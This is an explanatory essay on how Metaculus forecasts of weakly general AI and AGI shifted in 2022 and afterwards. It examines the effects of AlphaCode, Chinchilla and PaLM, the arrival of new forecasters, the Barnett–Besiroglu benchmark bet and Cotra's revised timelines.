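Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, because the models had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved. This matters more for timelines than the difficulty ratings suggest, because most human work can't be verified by a program. AlphaCode had example tests and AlphaProof had a computer to check its steps, but the 2025 models wrote ordinary prose that no program could verify. The medal is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said in 2022 that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction, but by less.

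## What Metaculus forecasts did, and the part played by PaLM and Chinchilla

Few people on either forum gave dates and probabilities for their timelines, as Christiano did. Hundreds of Metaculus users did, so the site has the best record of how opinion changed in early 2022, though that record has gaps.

A user who answers a date question on Metaculus enters a probability distribution over many years, not a single date. The site averages each user's latest distribution, giving recent ones more weight. The headline date is the median of the combined distribution, so the community considers the event equally likely to come before or after it.

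### What the questions ask for

The question that drew the most attention in 2022 is number 3479, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened in January 2020. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* gives its criteria as of June 2022. One system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
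- score 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Number 5121, the AGI question, is harder. It requires a system to:

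- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it;
- assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large test now usually called MMLU;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with a single answer to each.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the further condition that the system be "unified". The system must be able to explain its answers or report on its progress, so that four specialised programs joined together do not qualify.

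The AGI question therefore has a programming test, unlike the weakly general question. AlphaCode was far from passing it, since it had solved under 10% of the interview-level problems even with five submissions for each. Its method might not have been allowed anyway, because the rule excludes generating many outputs and selecting the best.

A third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), number 7398, is about programming alone. It opened in June 2021 and requires the AI to solve that share of problems on its first try. AlphaCode's best score on competition-level APPS problems was under 8%, again with five submissions.

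On these criteria, AlphaCode was modest direct progress towards one of the AGI question's four tests and none towards the weakly general question. It could still have moved either forecast if people took it as evidence that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought.

### The record from 2020 to June 2022

The following history comes from four online posts and their replies. On 12 April 2022 Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Metaculus forecast for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Six days later, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander discussed a further fall. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), another blog post, recorded the forecast date each time its author checked it. When Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short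 AGI timelines*, asked what people with short timelines believed, a reply listed the medians for both Metaculus questions.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI (3479) | AGI (5121) | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | | a reader of Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | a reader of Leong |
| Before the April fall | about 2042 | | implied by Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
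| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | a reply to Gaensbauer |
| June 2022 | October 2028 | April 2038 | Transpolitica |

The six-year fall was in the weakly general question, which had no programming test, though Leong wrote simply of "AGI". The question Leong described had 354 forecasters in April, so it can't have been the harder AGI question, which had only 239 in June.

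Ryan Carey raised a related objection under Leong's post. He pointed out that the question requires one system to do four things that AI could already almost do, and that such a system could not automate all human work. Leong had conceded in a footnote that the criteria fall short of what most people mean by AGI, but thought that meeting them would still have immense implications. The fall is still meaningful despite Carey's objection, but the median of 2036 was never a forecast of AI that could replace people.

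None of these posts records the forecast from the days around 2 February, when AlphaCode was announced. The nearest readings are 2047 in October 2021 and about 2042 just before the April fall. The forecast therefore fell by about five years during the five or six months between them. It could have dropped in February, drifted down slowly, or fallen before the announcement.

The AGI question provides some evidence for the last of these. In 2023 *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted that question's history. Gwern Branwen saw an upside-down V in the plot, because the date had drifted later through 2021 and then fallen steeply from about December. He could not think of anything pivotal that month. He wrote that if the break had come in or after February, one could have pointed to Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or two other DeepMind models, Gato and Flamingo. He did not list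 AlphaCode. The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, which was appearing at the time, may have caused the fall. According to Alexander, that debate shifted a Metaculus question on takeoff by a few percentage points.

Another reader thought the data too noisy to show which month the downturn began, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. That seems right, so the plot can't show that the downturn began before AlphaCode, and it doesn't support a separate fall in February either.

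### Chinchilla and PaLM

DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper on 29 March 2022. It covered how large a language model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of computing. Influential advice from OpenAI in 2020 had been to use most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. With ten times the computing, a laboratory would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that size and text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase.

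To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computing as its earlier model Gopher. The number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on almost five times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%, and because it was smaller, it also took much less compute to run. People drew from it the rule that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

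PaLM, which Google announced on 4 April, relied on greater scale. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, over four times as many as Chinchilla. It could explain jokes, and it solved 58% of a set of school maths word problems, slightly more than the previous best system, which had been specially trained for them. Only 5% of its training text was code, but Google reported that PaLM programmed about as well as OpenAI's Codex.

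PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. By Chinchilla's rule, Google could have used the same amount of computing to train a better model, with about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. Anyone who read both papers that week learned that the largest model yet was still improving with size, and that Google had missed an easy way to improve it further.

The PaLM and Chinchilla results were also directly relevant to the Metaculus criteria, unlike most of AlphaCode's. PaLM scored about 85% on a Winograd test, where the question on weakly general AI requires 90%, and 69% on MMLU, where the AGI question requires 90%.

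### News or newcomers

Leong attributed the fall to recent papers and linked four of them, labelled only a to d, from an anonymous LessWrong post. AlphaCode was probably not one of them, since it was already two months old. Alexander named DALL-E 2 (OpenAI's image generator), PaLM, Chinchilla and a paper on "Socratic Models", which he had not yet read. He did not mention AlphaCode.

Alexander also doubted that the papers were enough to explain the fall. The predicted time remaining had halved, from about twenty years to about ten, yet he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the past decade. His alternative explanation was a change of mood. In early April Yudkowsky had posted an essay on LessWrong saying that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. It contained little new about timelines, but it frightened people, and many Metaculus AI forecasters read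 LessWrong. Alexander, who called himself one of the panicky ones, worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others around them have.

The change of mood could have made the median date earlier without any existing forecaster changing their mind. Basil Halperin noted under Leong's post that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and another reader noted that about 60 of them had arrived in the last few days. If the newcomers joined because they were alarmed, their forecasts would have pulled the median earlier.

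If all forecasts count equally and none of the original 284 changed, the 70 newcomers could have moved the median at most to about the 38th percentile of the original forecasts. This would require all 70 to have given early dates. The median of the 354 forecasts is roughly the 177th, counting from the earliest. The first 177 would then include the 70 newcomers and 107 of the original forecasts, and the 107th of 284 is at about the 38th percentile.

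To turn that into a year, we have to guess the shape of the old forecasts. On 20 April the community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2032, four and ten years away. If the old forecasts had the same proportions, with a median twenty years away, their 25% point was eight years away and their 38th percentile, about halfway between the two, was around fourteen years away. That gives 2036, the year Leong reported. The match is partly luck, and the calculation assumes every newcomer had short timelines, but newcomers alone could just about have produced the fall to 2036.

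Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, however, so the newcomers' part may have been much larger. In its published formula, a forecast's weight grows as e^√n, where n is its place in order from oldest to newest. If that formula already applied in April 2022, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts carried about seven eighths of the total weight. Some of those surely came from existing forecasters revising their views, so the newcomers' own share was smaller. Still, the headline date mostly reflected the views of recent visitors to the page. At 2 p.m. on 19 April, the day after Alexander's post, the date was November 2032. By 5:30 the next morning, it was February 2032. A stream of new visitors explains this nine-month shift overnight better than any research result does.

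Halperin wanted to separate forecasters who had changed their minds from those who had just arrived, which was possible only with the individual forecasts. He added that the distinction would not matter in a market with real money, because new traders with better information are supposed to move the price. On a site without financial stakes, a shift in the forecast might just reflect a change in who was answering.

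Later forecasts are some evidence that the shift was not just passing panic. The date kept moving earlier after the excitement died down, reaching late 2028 or early 2029 by June, when the question had 497 forecasters. The date on the AGI question moved about seven years earlier between 20 April and June. New results kept arriving, though, including Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games, which is close to what "unified" was meant to capture.

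Forecasters also had reason to revise in this direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned in 2019. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of papers. The weakly general question consists almost entirely of benchmarks. But the 69 questions ran for a few years at most, so they provide little evidence about whether Metaculus users can predict the date of an event decades away.

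### A bet and a revised forecast

The anonymous post with the four papers had also put a probability above 30% on AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this badly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would happen in time:

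- over 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator;
- over 80% of competition-level APPS problems at the first attempt, the same bar as question 7398;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run with more than 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion worth of hardware;
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed;
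- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of January 2026. For 2030 they wanted 3 to 1 in their favour, so a taker would risk $3,000 to win $1,000 and would need to be more than 75% sure of winning. Several readers objected that someone who saw a 30% chance of imminent danger could consistently refuse such a bet. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that the events in their bet fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave AGI a 30% chance ought to be far more confident of these events. Other readers objected that pessimists could not use their winnings if they were dead, and proposed that the pessimist receive the money at once and repay it with interest if the world survives.

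The person who wrote the alarming post had retracted it by then, but still took the 2026 version of the bet, naming MMLU and APPS as the most likely of the seven. Another reader took the 2030 version at half stakes. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both long before the deadline. Barnett later thought the bet had been a bad one even for somebody with long timelines, because anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how fast the scores were rising. He had also said from the start that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and he learned little about that gap from losing the bet.

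Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a more careful forecaster than most, also shortened her timelines in August 2022. Her "biological anchors" report had used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, and when somebody would be willing to pay for it. Her median for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

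Her reasons included a lower bar for what would count as transformative. She also thought it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough. This takes far less compute than training on long tasks, where a model must finish a lengthy attempt before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Finally, progress had been surprisingly fast in some areas. Only this last reason is a direct response to results such as those of spring 2022.

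A reader of her *Two-year update* argued that Chinchilla should have moved her toward longer timelines. Her method starts from the size of network that a human-level AI would need. If a network of a given size needs more text than people had believed, training it costs more, and the date moves later. Alexander's readers had seen the same paper presented as a reason for shorter timelines, because it showed how to get a better model for the same money. Both readings are sound, since Chinchilla implies an earlier date when the forecast extrapolates from what a given budget can buy, but a later one when it fixes the size of the network in advance.

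### The forecasts since 2022

By 9 December 2022, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 30 October 2027. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the median was a little over two years away. At the end of October 2025, with about 1,700 forecasters, it was 17 October 2027, almost the same as in December 2022. The median for the AGI question was then June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between late 2028 and 2045.

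The Metaculus forecasts do not fit together well. In answers to a companion question, the median gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence was about 33 months. Weakly general AI was forecast for October 2027, so superintelligence would follow in mid-2030. That is three years before the forecast date on the AGI question, which requires a machine that can assemble a model car. Medians from different groups of people need not be consistent, but a discrepancy of this size suggests that many users answer each question without looking at the others.

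Barnett later came to think the AGI question's definition was out of date. In a comment under *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, he recommended a newer question of his, which uses a single long Turing test with expert judges and drops the programming test. Question 7398, which is only about programming, had attracted just 139 forecasters by March 2025. Their median was 2027, which looks late given the gold-medal performances of 2025, but the question cannot resolve until someone publishes an APPS score, and developers had mostly moved on to harder benchmarks.
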